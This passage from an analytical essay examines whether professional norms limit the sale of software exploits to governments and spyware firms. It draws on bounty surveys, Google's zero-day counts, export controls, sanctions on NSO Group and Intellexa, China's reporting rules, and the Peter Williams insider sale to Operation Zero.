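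These results are hard to reconcile with Sridhar and Ng's suggestion that money is secondary. They agree with Algarni's conclusion in *The Historical Relationship between the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle and Vulnerability Markets*, based on data on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, that most discoverers work mainly for financial reward. Money can be the most important single motive even when the other motives together outweigh it. Eight of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said something else mattered more to them than money. One looked for programmes that paid nothing, because bugs were easier to find there, and another said, "I just want to make companies secure."

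The survey defined reputation as ranking points or a public following, and bounty hunters evidently don't care very much about either. This is some evidence against the idea that a norm would work through esteem, though hunters may care more about the opinion of close colleagues. Nearly all the interviewees described a community that exchanges techniques and answers questions, and learning, the second most important benefit, depends heavily on it. Being shut out of that community would be a real penalty. But the survey asked only about bounty work, so none of its 54 factors concerned what colleagues would think of selling a flaw to an attacker.

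In the interviews, hunters complained most about companies that ignored their reports, disputed how serious a flaw was, or fixed it and paid less than expected. One person said that exploiting bugs became more attractive when programmes were frustrating. This single remark suggests that bad treatment by companies could weaken the norm against exploiting bugs, and that higher rewards alone wouldn't restore it.

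Frustrated or nervous researchers may more often do nothing than sell a flaw elsewhere. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers, in which nearly a quarter had kept a flaw to themselves because the affected company had no policy protecting them from being sued. An unreported flaw therefore hasn't necessarily been sold to someone else.

### Questions about selling

Few surveys ask directly about offensive buyers, and the closest ones ask a slightly different question. InformationWeek's *BlackHat Poll Warns Against Auctioning Off Security Information* describes a poll by the security company Symantec, conducted in connection with Black Hat, a large hacker conference. In it, 59 per cent said that researchers should be paid for information about a flaw regardless of who ultimately bought it. If respondents took the question literally, most of them rejected even the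 norm against supplying abusive governments. But many may have meant only that finding flaws is work that deserves pay, which was the main point of dispute between researchers and software makers at the time. Respondents could also think that others may sell to anyone without being willing to do so themselves.

The Awareness and Adoption Working Group, whose members came from business, government and civil society, received 414 responses to a survey of researchers, 92 per cent of whom generally practised some form of coordinated disclosure. Uchill (2016), apparently reporting on the same survey, adds that only 15 per cent expected payment for reporting a bug to a company, while 70 per cent expected the company to keep them informed about the patch.

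The 15 per cent is consistent with the ranking of money in the survey by Akgul and colleagues. Many companies offered no bounty in 2016, so a researcher could want payment without expecting it, and people who report flaws to any company are a broader group than people who hunt for bounties. Both percentages are weak evidence about sales, because someone who generally coordinates disclosure may still sell the occasional exploit, and regular sellers have little reason to fill in a survey about reporting.

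People who know both sides of the trade do describe a conflict between pay and conscience. The exploit seller Stephen Sims told Infosecurity Magazine that intermediaries with government customers pay much more, but may use the research to attack people instead of fixing the flaw. Gorenc, whose Zero Day Initiative competes for the same researchers, similarly warned in The Register in 2018 that a seller doesn't know how a government will use a bug. The warning served his interests, but he must have thought it would put some sellers off.

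### Do bounties compete with offensive buyers?

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a theoretical article in the journal Management Science, treats bounty hunters and attackers as people drawn from one population. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a company and a number of hackers who all search for the same flaw. Each chooses how much effort x to put in, and the probability that searcher i finds the flaw first is:

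xᵢ / (sum of everyone's effort + d)

The constant d represents the difficulty of the search and allows for the possibility that nobody succeeds. When the company offers a bounty, hackers who would gain less than the bounty by misusing the flaw report it instead, while those who would gain more still misuse it. A bounty improves security overall in this model, but it can also lead the remaining attackers to try harder.

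If the model is roughly right, a bounty competes only with offers of about the same size. Most criminal prices for ordinary exploits fall within that range. A reward of $101,010 is small compared with the millions that brokers advertise for phone exploits, but it takes much less work to earn.

Some evidence suggests that bounties have drawn flaws away from criminals. Jared Semrau of the security company FireEye told Fifth Domain that his firm had recorded only three sellers of zero-days on the dark web so far that year, compared with at least 32 at the peak in 2013. He attributed the drop partly to larger bounty programmes, but also mentioned arrests and greater caution among sellers. According to the same article, the trade now operated in the open, so some sellers who left the dark web may have moved to legal brokers. In that case, attackers could have as many exploits as before despite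 the drop in black-market sales.

Zrahia and colleagues also expect an increase in bounty programmes to shift sales away from the grey and black markets, but they didn't test this, and their data contain no sales to brokers. Wang and colleagues couldn't observe brokers' offers, and their study left out Google's separate bounties for Chrome and Android, the Google products that brokers want most. The rise in Tier 0 reports amounts to about 18 extra bugs in six months, mostly in online services that Google can repair itself. Few of these bugs are likely to have been sold to an intelligence agency otherwise.

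Most bounty work seems to come from people whom offensive buyers would never have employed. Many are students and part-timers. They report flaws in websites and usually stop at a proof of concept. Doubling their number or their pay would do little to reduce the supply of phone exploits.

The overlap is real but confined to a small number of experts. Vitaliy Toropov reported dozens of flaws to defensive programmes before he sold exploits to Hacking Team, and the veterans in Google's programme showed that skilled people will change targets when pay changes. For these experts, a bounty probably works together with a norm. Even if it doesn't match a broker's offer, it reduces the income a researcher gives up by refusing, so a weaker scruple is enough to keep her on the defensive side. The number of experts who have made that choice is unknown, because a company that receives a valuable report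 doesn't learn whether a broker had offered more.

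## What government purchasing and counts of exploits in use show

If many researchers had turned down offensive buyers, those buyers would have waited longer, accepted worse exploits or gone without. American officials and contractors complain about supply, but they mostly blame the difficulty of the work and the government's buying rules. Attackers still use dozens of new zero-days every year.

### How an exploit reaches an American agency

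The fullest account of American purchasing comes from DeSombre Bernsen, who did her research between June 2024 and March 2025. She collected data on hacking contests and interviewed current and former officials, along with people who run or work for exploit companies in the United States and its closest intelligence allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). She focused on purchases for foreign intelligence and military use, not policing. Most interviewees spoke anonymously, and one was her husband, who manages a DARPA programme that she discusses.

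Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, calls her account of American purchasing excellent but finds the Chinese half less insightful, because it describes what Americans think about China's system. The insiders she interviewed were also unlikely to include people who refused to enter the trade, which limits what the interviews can show about professional norms.

An exploit from a researcher without connections often passes through one or more middlemen before it reaches a large defence contractor such as L3Harris or RTX. It may also pass through a small firm that needs one more component for an exploit chain. The small firm rarely holds the contract itself, because contract holders must have their financial systems audited and meet federal security rules, and secret work also requires cleared staff and a cleared facility. Some agencies have staff who can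 adapt a single exploit, while others need a finished product that works without further engineering.

An exploit's price can rise several-fold between the researcher and the final customer. A former official in the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who didn't know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million. Ordinary commissions can't explain an increase that large. Industry insiders told Roberts and colleagues that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 per cent, and even at 15 per cent, it would take about 15 resales to turn $100,000 into $750,000. Most of the difference must come from the researcher's ignorance of prices, the work of making the exploit reliable, and contractors' larger margins.

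A gap that wide would also help agencies withstand a boycott. If some researchers refused to sell, an agency that bought directly from the others could pay them several times as much without spending more in total. For other reasons, DeSombre Bernsen recommends a similar approach, in which a government-sponsored broker could buy from individuals and small firms.

American agencies also depend heavily on foreigners. Company founders said they hired people from Europe, South America and allied countries. At the 2024 Pwn2Own contest in Ireland, where teams break into real products, only four of the 17 teams were American. Contests measure skill, not willingness to sell, but the results fit what the founders said. Some government customers informally restrict the nationalities of people working on their contracts, but interviewees said foreigners' work still got in through middlemen. A norm followed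 only by Americans would therefore leave agencies with plenty of other suppliers.

### Sellers who struggle to find buyers

DeSombre Bernsen describes selling exploits as a "feast-or-famine" business in which a firm may rely on one or two big sales a year to cover its costs, and a single faulty bug can threaten a small company with bankruptcy. Some customers won't say what they want to break into because they fear revealing their targets, so firms may build exploits that nobody intends to buy. If refusals had made exploits scarce, the remaining sellers should have steady work.

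Firms turn customers away, but often for commercial reasons. Some agencies object when a vendor sells to another part of the government. Vendors told DeSombre Bernsen that they sometimes avoided offering even unrelated products to other agencies so as not to upset an existing customer. Agencies rarely buy together to share the cost, because moving money between them takes too long.

When a flaw sold as exclusive turns up elsewhere, the buyer can't easily tell a secret resale from an independent discovery. In 2021, the Taiwanese researcher Orange Tsai reported a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server two days after a Chinese state-linked group began using it. Either Tsai and the group found the flaw independently, or someone obtained Tsai's work.

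DeSombre Bernsen thinks independent discoveries are becoming more common because so many researchers study the same few products. An interviewee told Roberts and colleagues that "all eyes are trained on the same targets". This weakens the effect of an individual refusal, because if one researcher withholds a flaw in a popular phone, another seller may soon find it. That is less likely with an industrial system that few people study.

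### Whether stigma keeps people out

DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees gave three reasons why people stay in exploit development: belief in the mission, money and enjoyment of the challenge. Many of those who believe in the mission are probably former government employees, and others want their work "used for good". For these people, ethics is a reason to sell to a government they trust.

Most exploit developers leave within ten years for safer parts of the security industry. DeSombre Bernsen attributes this to the risks of the business, including unreliable income and attention from foreign spies. North Korea, for example, has been trying to steal exploits from researchers around the world since at least 2022. She doesn't mention disapproval from colleagues as a reason for leaving.

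She comes closest to describing a norm's effect when she writes that anti-government feeling among American hackers "likely contributes" to the difficulty of maintaining a supply of offensive talent. She traces this feeling to the years when the police treated hackers as criminals. In Operation Sundevil in 1990, for example, the Secret Service seized more than 40 computers from teenagers in 14 cities. Hackers who remember such raids may distrust the government without objecting to exploits themselves.

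This distrust may not reduce the supply of exploits to the government. DeSombre Bernsen says hackers are noticeably more receptive to private companies that support their community, including ones that work closely with the government. Someone who would never join the National Security Agency may therefore work for a small firm whose exploits reach the agency.

DeSombre Bernsen also gives more ordinary explanations for the recruitment problem. Of the 461 university centres that the agency recognises for cybersecurity, only 21 are certified to train students in offensive operations. New graduates typically need at least another year of training before they can produce an exploit that a customer would buy. Defensive companies and bounty programmes also attract people who might otherwise have applied for offensive work. She doesn't estimate how much each factor reduces recruitment, but the training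 problem would exist even if every hacker approved of the work.

Sentiment also varies by country. China's early hacker groups were openly patriotic, which she thinks made it easier for the state to recruit their members. Sellers elsewhere may not care who the customer is. Thomas Lim, who ran the Singaporean exploit firm COSEINC, said on a podcast in 2014 that he would "not have a problem selling something to the Chinese government". He doubted that the Chinese military would buy directly from a foreign company, but said it could always buy through someone else.

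### Losing control after the first sale

Even a seller who cares who the customer is may be unable to act on that concern. Roberts and colleagues held two online roundtables in late 2025 with people from the offensive industry and researchers who study it, and interviewed some brokers individually. They combined these accounts with known cases, most of which involve complete spyware products.

In one of these cases, the Bangladeshi government obtained surveillance technology in 2021 that came from Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. An Intellexa reseller called Passitora had sold it to Toru Group, a Swiss company operating out of the British Virgin Islands. In 2018, Bangladesh had bought Israeli-made surveillance equipment through resellers in Hungary and Thailand, although its law banned direct trade with Israel. In Mexico, resellers of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware wrote vague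 contracts that hid both the product and its maker.

A researcher who sells one component of such a product deals only with the next buyer. She can ask where the component is going, but the broker may not know, or may sell the same exploit to several vendors. Roberts and colleagues heard that brokers have an incentive to sell an exploit more than once because demand is concentrated on a few kinds. To be confident that a particular government won't get her work, she would have to stop selling or sell directly to an end user she trusted, which few independent researchers can do.

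Even spyware makers can lose track of their products. The chief executive of Memento Labs, formerly Hacking Team, said that a customer had misused outdated versions of its malware. The claim served his interests, but old versions do continue to circulate.

Intermediaries also exclude some buyers by raising prices. A reseller called MATIC added nearly $1.5 million to the price of Pegasus when it supplied Poland's anti-corruption bureau. Roberts and colleagues conclude that such mark-ups put the best products out of reach of smaller states and agencies. Some governments probably go without because they can't afford the products, but a government that sellers shun can still buy them if it has enough money to pay the mark-up.

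### Google's yearly counts

Purchases are secret, but some exploits come to light when defenders catch attackers using them. Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days, by which it means flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch existed. Charrier and colleagues, who compiled the latest report, give these figures for the past three years:

| Zero-days that attackers used | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
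|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Desktop and phone operating systems | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| Phone operating systems only | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Attributed to Chinese state-linked groups | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| Attributed to criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Totals were lower before 2021, and the table shows no steady decline for any type of target or attacker.

In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors (companies that sell spyware to governments) than to traditional state espionage groups. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that Google could attribute 42 of the 90, and that vendors had definitely or probably used 18 of those. Decipher's *Google* (2026) attributes 15 to state espionage groups, and Google attributed the other nine to criminals. Computer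 Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* counts only the firm attributions, with 15 for vendors and 12 for states. Vendors lead by three on either count, which is a small margin given that 48 zero-days remain unattributed.

Commercial vendors' 18 zero-days are 43 per cent of those that Google attributed but only 20 per cent of the total. The two percentages are easy to confuse. DeSombre Bernsen writes that Google attributed around 50 per cent of all the zero-days it found in use in 2023 and 2024 to commercial vendors. According to Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google’s List of Zero-Day Exploits for the First Time*, Google made a narrower claim in its 2024 report, that vendors accounted for half of the exploits linked to governments.

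The narrower version is also the only one that fits Google's later statement that 2025 was the first year in which vendors accounted for more zero-days than state groups. If so, vendors can't have accounted for more than half of the government-linked total in 2023 or 2024. Google attributed ten of the 100 zero-days in 2023 to criminals, so vendors could have used at most 45 of the other 90, and only if Google had identified the user of every one. In 2025, it couldn't identify the user for more than half of the zero-days.

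The vendors' growing share is still a bad sign for the norm against supplying abusive governments. Spyware firms have attracted more public criticism than any other part of the trade, and some of their customers have used zero-days against journalists and dissidents. Charrier and colleagues conclude that these firms give a wider range of customers access to zero-days than ever before. A government that can't find or write its own exploits can buy the finished service.

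### What the counts miss

These figures cover only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, so they depend on how well defenders look as well as on how many exploits exist. Better detection could therefore hide a substantial fall in supply. If defenders had, hypothetically, caught 30 per cent of the zero-days in use in 2024 and 45 per cent in 2025, the real number would have fallen from 260 to 200, even though Google's count rose from 78 to 90.

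Detection also varies by product. Routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network often can't run software that detects intruders, so Google thinks its count of 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 is too low. Spyware vendors have become better at hiding, which would make their measured share too low as well. But specialists hunt for spyware on the phones of people at risk, and may recognise a familiar vendor's tools more easily than those of an unknown intelligence service.

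Another problem is that Google counts flaws, whereas a buyer wants working access. Several of the phone attacks that researchers found in 2025 used chains of three or more flaws, and researchers also recovered more complete chains than in earlier years. The rise from nine phone zero-days to 15 may therefore reflect a smaller rise in usable attacks, or none.

Despite these problems, the counts are good evidence against a severe shortage, because poor detection can only make them too low. Attackers used at least 90 zero-days in 2025, including nine used by criminals, who generally have less money than states. The counts are much weaker evidence about whether supply would have been somewhat larger if nobody had disapproved of selling.

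### Stockpiles and the decision to disclose

A government can also keep exploits for years, which protects it from a temporary loss of suppliers. The best data on this are still from Ablon and Bogart's 2017 study. According to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*, their roughly 200 zero-days came from a company that sold to governments and other customers on the grey market, and some experts thought the American government held about the same number.

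The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, but their lifespans varied widely. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5, according to the study's summary, which the blogger Durusau reproduced. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted whether a flaw would last.

A simple calculation shows what such long lives mean for a boycott. If a buyer holds S exploits with an average life of L years, it needs S/L new ones each year to replace those it loses. For 200 exploits and 6.9 years, that is 29 a year. If new supply suddenly falls by half and exploits keep expiring at the same average rate, the stock after t years is:

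100 + 100·e^(−t/6.9)

If half its suppliers boycott it, the buyer still has 187 exploits after one year and 148 after five. An agency could hardly notice a one-year boycott of this size. If exploits lasted only two years on average, it would need 100 new ones a year to maintain the same stock, and a boycott by half its suppliers would leave it with 161 after one year and 108 after five.

Today's agencies are probably closer to the second case for phones and browsers, whose makers now patch quickly and employ teams to hunt for flaws. An update can also break an exploit without fixing the flaw it uses. A norm would therefore affect buyers of phone exploits sooner than it would have affected buyers in 2017, if enough suppliers followed it.

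The same figures matter to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the US government's review of whether to keep a flaw secret or disclose it. The White House published its charter in November 2017. When an agency buys a single exploit, the departments weigh its value for intelligence, military or police work against the danger of leaving everyone who uses the product exposed. If they disclose the flaw, the agency loses its access, usually for good, once people install the patch. A separate 2023 executive order covers complete spyware products and addresses security risks and abuse by foreign governments.

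The danger of keeping a flaw depends partly on how likely someone else is to find it. Ablon and Bogart's figure of 5.7 per cent a year for public disclosure seems to favour keeping flaws, particularly for short periods. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk over the first 90 days at less than 1 per cent. At a constant 5.7 per cent a year, however, the risk would reach about 25 per cent after five years.

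Lawfare also points out that critics of secrecy worry mainly that a hostile intelligence service will find the same flaw and keep quiet about it. Ablon and Bogart measured only how often flaws became public, and their collection was small and possibly unusual. A low rate of public disclosure is reassuring about criminals who copy published exploits, but much less so about a rival agency.

The review makes it harder for a researcher with ethical concerns to judge a sale to an American agency, because she has no say in whether the agency uses her exploit or the government has the flaw fixed. The Benton Institute noted in 2017 that American officials had long refused to reveal how many zero-days they held or how long they kept them.

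### Whether states went without

States as a group have been able to get exploits. But American agencies have trouble getting reliable, undetectable attacks on the newest phones at prices they can afford, and some smaller states can't afford such attacks at all. This scarcity is limited to the top of the market, and technical difficulty explains most of it.

DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees recalled that developing an exploit took days or weeks in the early 2000s, while it now takes six to 18 months. They attributed the change to better defences, which force developers to specialise in one product, combine several flaws and keep repairing the exploit as the product's maker issues updates. American agencies make exploits even scarcer by insisting on stealth and reliability. She suggests that the military could use more n-days, which are exploits for publicly known flaws.

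Attackers' choice of targets also suggests that difficulty is the main cause. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days that Google counted in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Google attributes the drop to stronger browser security, but says attackers may also be hiding better. Business software and network equipment accounted for a record 48 per cent. Many of the flaws in these products were basic mistakes, such as running what a user had typed as a command without checking it first.

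Even phones can have weakly defended software. Charrier and colleagues describe an attack on Samsung phones that used a single flaw in the software for reading images, which lacked several standard protections. The flaw gave attackers access to all the photos and videos on the phone. Attackers seem to target the weakest defences. A general reluctance to write exploits should have reduced attacks on network equipment as well as browsers.

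Phone zero-days rose again in 2025, and Google reports that spyware vendors in particular found new ways around recent protections. A norm specifically against spyware could have reduced attacks on phones more than other attacks, since these vendors concentrate on phones and browsers. But they could still hire or buy the skill they needed, despite any disapproval they faced.

Norms may still have had a small effect. In the supply and demand model, if a tenth of suppliers refuse and supply is inelastic, buyers get 6 per cent fewer exploits. That would reduce a year's count of detected zero-days from 96 to about 90, a much smaller change than the fall from 100 to 78 between 2023 and 2024. An effect of that size could not be detected in Google's counts or the interviews.

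Disclosure caused the clearest case of governments losing exploits they were already using. According to DeSombre Bernsen, Google's Project Zero shut down several Western counterterrorism operations in 2020 and 2021 by exposing the Android and Chrome flaws they depended on. Some people in the industry were angry that Google had acted without regard to who was using the flaws. The governments already had the exploits, so a refusal to sell would have come too late to stop the operations.

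## What happened when laws and sanctions restricted the trade

Since 2013, governments have tried to restrict the exploit trade with export licences, blacklists, sanctions and criminal charges. Such measures should usually influence a seller more than colleagues' disapproval does, so if they hardly affected supply, professional norms alone probably did even less. This inference is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't certain, because professional norms can influence sellers outside a law's jurisdiction.

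Fidler (2024), in *Zero Progress on Zero-Days*, describes the decade from 2014 as a history of failed attempts to control spyware and the exploits it depends on. Meanwhile, a global market developed where governments can buy ready-made surveillance software. Fidler concludes that states should build coalitions of willing countries instead of pressing large existing organizations to act. She also thinks export controls and sanctions should target specific bad actors, not particular technologies, and that governments should be more open about their own use of spyware.

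### Export controls on intrusion software

The main attempt to restrict a technology came in December 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement added items related to "intrusion software" to its control lists. The Arrangement was a group of 41 states that coordinated export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The new entries covered systems for creating, delivering or controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not exploits as such. Each member state then had to write its own licensing rules. Supporters expected governments to refuse a licence when a spyware company wanted to sell to a repressive state.

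Defenders quickly noticed the controls, because a researcher who explains a flaw to a software maker in another country may be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences for ordinary security work. HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. The department shelved the draft, and in December 2017 the member states exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

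The effect on offensive sales is much harder to find. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it in 2016, after the company's emails leaked, but its spyware was still turning up in many countries two years later. Israel, home to several leading spyware firms, isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia is, but each member state decides for itself which exports to allow.

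Germany provides the best evidence that the controls could work. Prosecutors there investigated FinFisher, a spyware company that had grown out of the Gamma group, for supplying Turkey without a licence. They moved to seize its money, and the company filed for insolvency in 2022. FinFisher was much easier to catch than a freelancer who emails code to a foreign broker, because it had offices, bank accounts and managers in a country whose prosecutors were prepared to act.

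So the controls mostly inconvenienced people who wanted to obey them, at least until the 2017 exemptions. A professional taboo on building or sharing exploits would probably have the same problem, because the researchers most likely to respect it are the ones who would have reported their findings to the software's maker.

### China's rules on contests and reporting

China has changed where its researchers' discoveries go, though not to reduce the supply of exploits. In 2018, the government stopped Chinese teams from entering foreign hacking contests, which they had often won. Payouts at the Zero Day Initiative's spring Pwn2Own contest fell from $833,000 in 2017 to $267,000 in 2018. Prize money is a rough measure, and some entries may have failed for other reasons, but the absence of the Chinese teams must explain much of the drop. Other teams made up the loss within a few years, and the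 contest awarded more than $1.1 million in Vancouver in 2024.

China's new rules on reporting software flaws took effect in September 2021. Companies that make or supply an affected product must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, while the state only encourages independent researchers to report. The rules also ban sharing unpublished flaws abroad, except with the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher may still tell Apple about a flaw in the iPhone. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the rules more broadly, as requiring that the ministry learn of every discovery within two days and as banning disclosure to foreigners.

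In late 2021, an employee of Alibaba's cloud business reported Log4Shell, an extremely dangerous flaw in a widely used piece of free software, to the foundation that maintained the software. This followed the profession's norm of coordinated disclosure, but the ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly told the Chinese government as well.

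China's Ministry of State Security also rewards researchers and firms that contribute to its vulnerability database. According to Recorded Future, they receive money, certificates, honorary titles and better access to government contracts. The official honours add to China's legal powers and serve much the same purpose as the respect from colleagues that sustains a professional norm. The number of universities, laboratories and companies that supply the database as "technical support units" has grown significantly since 2021.

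These organisations also produce most of China's reports to the makers of affected products and the wider security community, and Recorded Future finds that the total number of such reports keeps falling. It infers that the state is keeping more flaws for its own use. This is plausible, particularly as contests have also become more secretive. The Tianfu Cup, which China started after withdrawing from foreign contests, held no public event in 2024, and the Matrix Cup revealed almost nothing about the exploits entered for its $2.75 million in prizes. But the analysis gives no yearly totals from before and after the rules, and it can't show how many of the missing reports went to the government, or how many flaws researchers kept, reported anonymously or never looked for.

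Counts of attacks don't settle whether China is stockpiling zero-days either. Recorded Future suggests that China has been using them more selectively, since analysts attributed fewer to it in 2024 than in 2023. But one low year is weak evidence of a stockpile, and Google's count for 2025 rose again almost to the 2023 level.

China's experience does show that a government with authority over researchers' employers can redirect their work faster than a profession is likely to. The Chinese government also had a use for the flaws it collected, so it was not asking researchers to stop using a valuable skill. Other governments may adopt this approach. In October 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reported that Russian lawmakers were discussing a bill to make researchers tell the state about every flaw they found. If more governments do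 this, a researcher who refuses to sell to her own country's intelligence service may have to give it her work anyway.

### American measures against spyware firms

The United States tried what Fidler recommends by targeting particular companies. In November 2021, the Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus, on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American goods and technology. It did so because NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. In July 2023 it added Intellexa, whose Predator spyware can take over a phone with one click from the victim or none. The Biden administration also used financial sanctions, visa bans and international agreements. It evidently hoped to cut these firms off from suppliers and investors and to deter others from the same business.

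NSO suffered after the listing. Rep. Summer Lee, a Democrat who wants strict limits on spyware, wrote in 2026 that the company's finances had declined severely. This is a critic's summary, but NSO's lobbying supports it. The company spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. Some of that spending came before the listing, but getting off the list became the campaign's main aim. WhatsApp and Apple were suing NSO at around the same time, so the government's measures weren't its only problem.

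Public reports of abuse had barely hurt Hacking Team's business, and NSO had also survived years of them before the listing. Such reports seem to have done much more damage once a government attached commercial consequences to them.

NSO at least found a way to recover from the damage. Kabri reports in *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* that the company was completing its sale to American investors led by Hollywood producer Robert Simonds, and that executives hoped the deal would get it off the blacklist. Its new chairman, David Friedman, had been ambassador to Israel in Donald Trump's first term and promised to recruit American police agencies as customers. NSO has since argued in court that an American law enforcement or intelligence agency can be expected to use Pegasus. In spring 2026, Rep. Summer Lee demanded that the Commerce Department explain its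 dealings with NSO by 20 May.

Intellexa benefited from the change of government too. The Treasury lifted sanctions on several people connected with it, including a former senior executive and the owner of a company that had processed Intellexa's payments. The Record called this a reversal of the Biden administration's policy. Sanctions deter companies less if they can expect the next president to lift them.

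The industry as a whole seems to have kept growing. The first survey in the Mythical Beasts project, described on American University's *Mythical Beasts & Where to Find Them* page, mapped 435 entities in 42 countries. The second, by Roberts and colleagues, covers 561 entities in 46 countries, a 29 per cent increase in entities. Part of the increase comes from older entities that the first survey had missed. The total includes investors, holding companies and individuals as well as spyware makers, so it is a poor measure of how many exploits were sold.

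The increase in American investment is more striking. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* (2025) gives 31 American investors, up from 11 the year before. The survey's own text, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Surveying the Global Spyware Market* (2025), has 12 in the first edition and 20 new ones in 2024. On either count, the number rose steeply in the country that had done the most to punish the industry. Lawfare's *Good News* argues that this gives Washington a chance for more control, since not all spyware is abusive and American owners are easier to regulate. American owners may be easier to regulate in principle, but their ownership restrains a company only if the government wants to restrain it, and NSO's new owners were hoping for looser restrictions.

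Firms can also escape a listing by changing their names, their corporate structure or the country they operate from, as Sherman, Roberts and Graham (2025) discuss. Even when a firm does none of this, the listing loses most of its effect because customers can go to a rival. In the supply and demand model, losing one supplier in ten reduces sales only slightly, so a sanction that ruins a company may barely affect the market. In 2025, four years after NSO was listed, commercial vendors overtook state espionage groups in the number of zero-days Google attributed to them.

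### A voluntary code for states

The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in February 2024, is close to the coalition Fidler proposes. In April 2025, more than 20 states endorsed its code of practice on commercial hacking tools. Among other things, they agreed to supervise their own agencies' use of such tools and to consider a vendor's conduct before buying from it. Like a professional norm, the code is voluntary and has no penalties. Companies also take part, and Google's *Coruna* (2026) describes Google as a committed participant.

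Nobody has yet measured any effect of the code on sales. The code was only months old in 2025, so the number of spyware zero-days found that year is not fair evidence against it. Governments that use spyware against dissidents have little reason to join the code, or to comply if they do.

A norm among buyers may still be more promising than one among sellers. States are the main customers, so a couple of dozen of them could seriously reduce a vendor's revenue by refusing to deal with any firm that also supplied abusive governments, without having to persuade thousands of researchers. Vendors would probably take notice, as the Grugq's loss of his government customers suggests, although those customers were protecting their own secrecy. But states would make a real sacrifice if they refused an excellent exploit because of the vendor's other clients.

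### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Many sellers who reject a general norm against offensive work accept a rule of selling only to their own government and its allies. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, follows that rule and sells to the intelligence agencies of the United States and its four closest intelligence allies. L3Harris formed Trenchant in 2018 from two Australian firms, one of which had built the tool the FBI used to open the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone.

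Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams sold eight of Trenchant's exploit components to Operation Zero, the Russian broker known for its $20 million offer. He had seemed a very reliable employee. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, where his team checked products for use on classified networks, and by 2016 he had joined one of the companies that became Trenchant. The journalist Kim Zetter reconstructs the sales from court documents in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

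In April 2022, Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and agreed on a price of about $240,000 for the first component. He copied code from the company's isolated network to a portable drive, moved it to his own computer and removed anything that identified him or Trenchant. Operation Zero may never have known who he was. Each component had its own contract, usually with staged payments, and one included three months of support at $10,000 a month.

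At some point, Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians, but he kept selling. In October 2024, Trenchant promoted him to general manager and learned that a foreign broker had some of its tools. The company had Williams oversee the internal investigation. The following February, he suspended a developer, whom the company later dismissed, apparently on suspicion of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. The developer said he worked only on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome exploits.

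Williams signed his last contract, for $500,000, in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating. When he met agents on 2 July, he described his own method as a way an insider might have copied the code. On 6 August they confronted him with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed. He pleaded guilty in October to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervision, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and $35 million in restitution. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered $10 million in restitution to the two companies, in addition to an earlier order for $1.3 million. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*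 says prosecutors accused neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing.

Operation Zero's contracts promised Williams more than $4 million in total, an average of over $500,000 for each component. The usual figure of $1.3 million covers only the payments he received upfront. A contract from December 2023 promised $2 million for one component, which, according to the court documents, was consistent with what the broker had advertised three months earlier. Prosecutors said Williams chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market. This is some evidence that a buyer whom most Western researchers avoid has to pay extra, and that the extra money attracts someone willing to ignore the rule.

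### What the case shows about selling only to allies

Williams's lawyer argued that the components weren't classified and that Trenchant could have sold them to any customer without the government's permission. If so, no law required the company to sell only to allied governments, and the restriction was a business policy supported by professional loyalty. Conditions for such a norm were very favorable. Williams told the court that most of his friends since 2007 had come from intelligence or cybersecurity. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* puts his earnings from Trenchant over the period of the thefts at more than $2.25 million, though he told the court about burnout, depression and financial difficulties.

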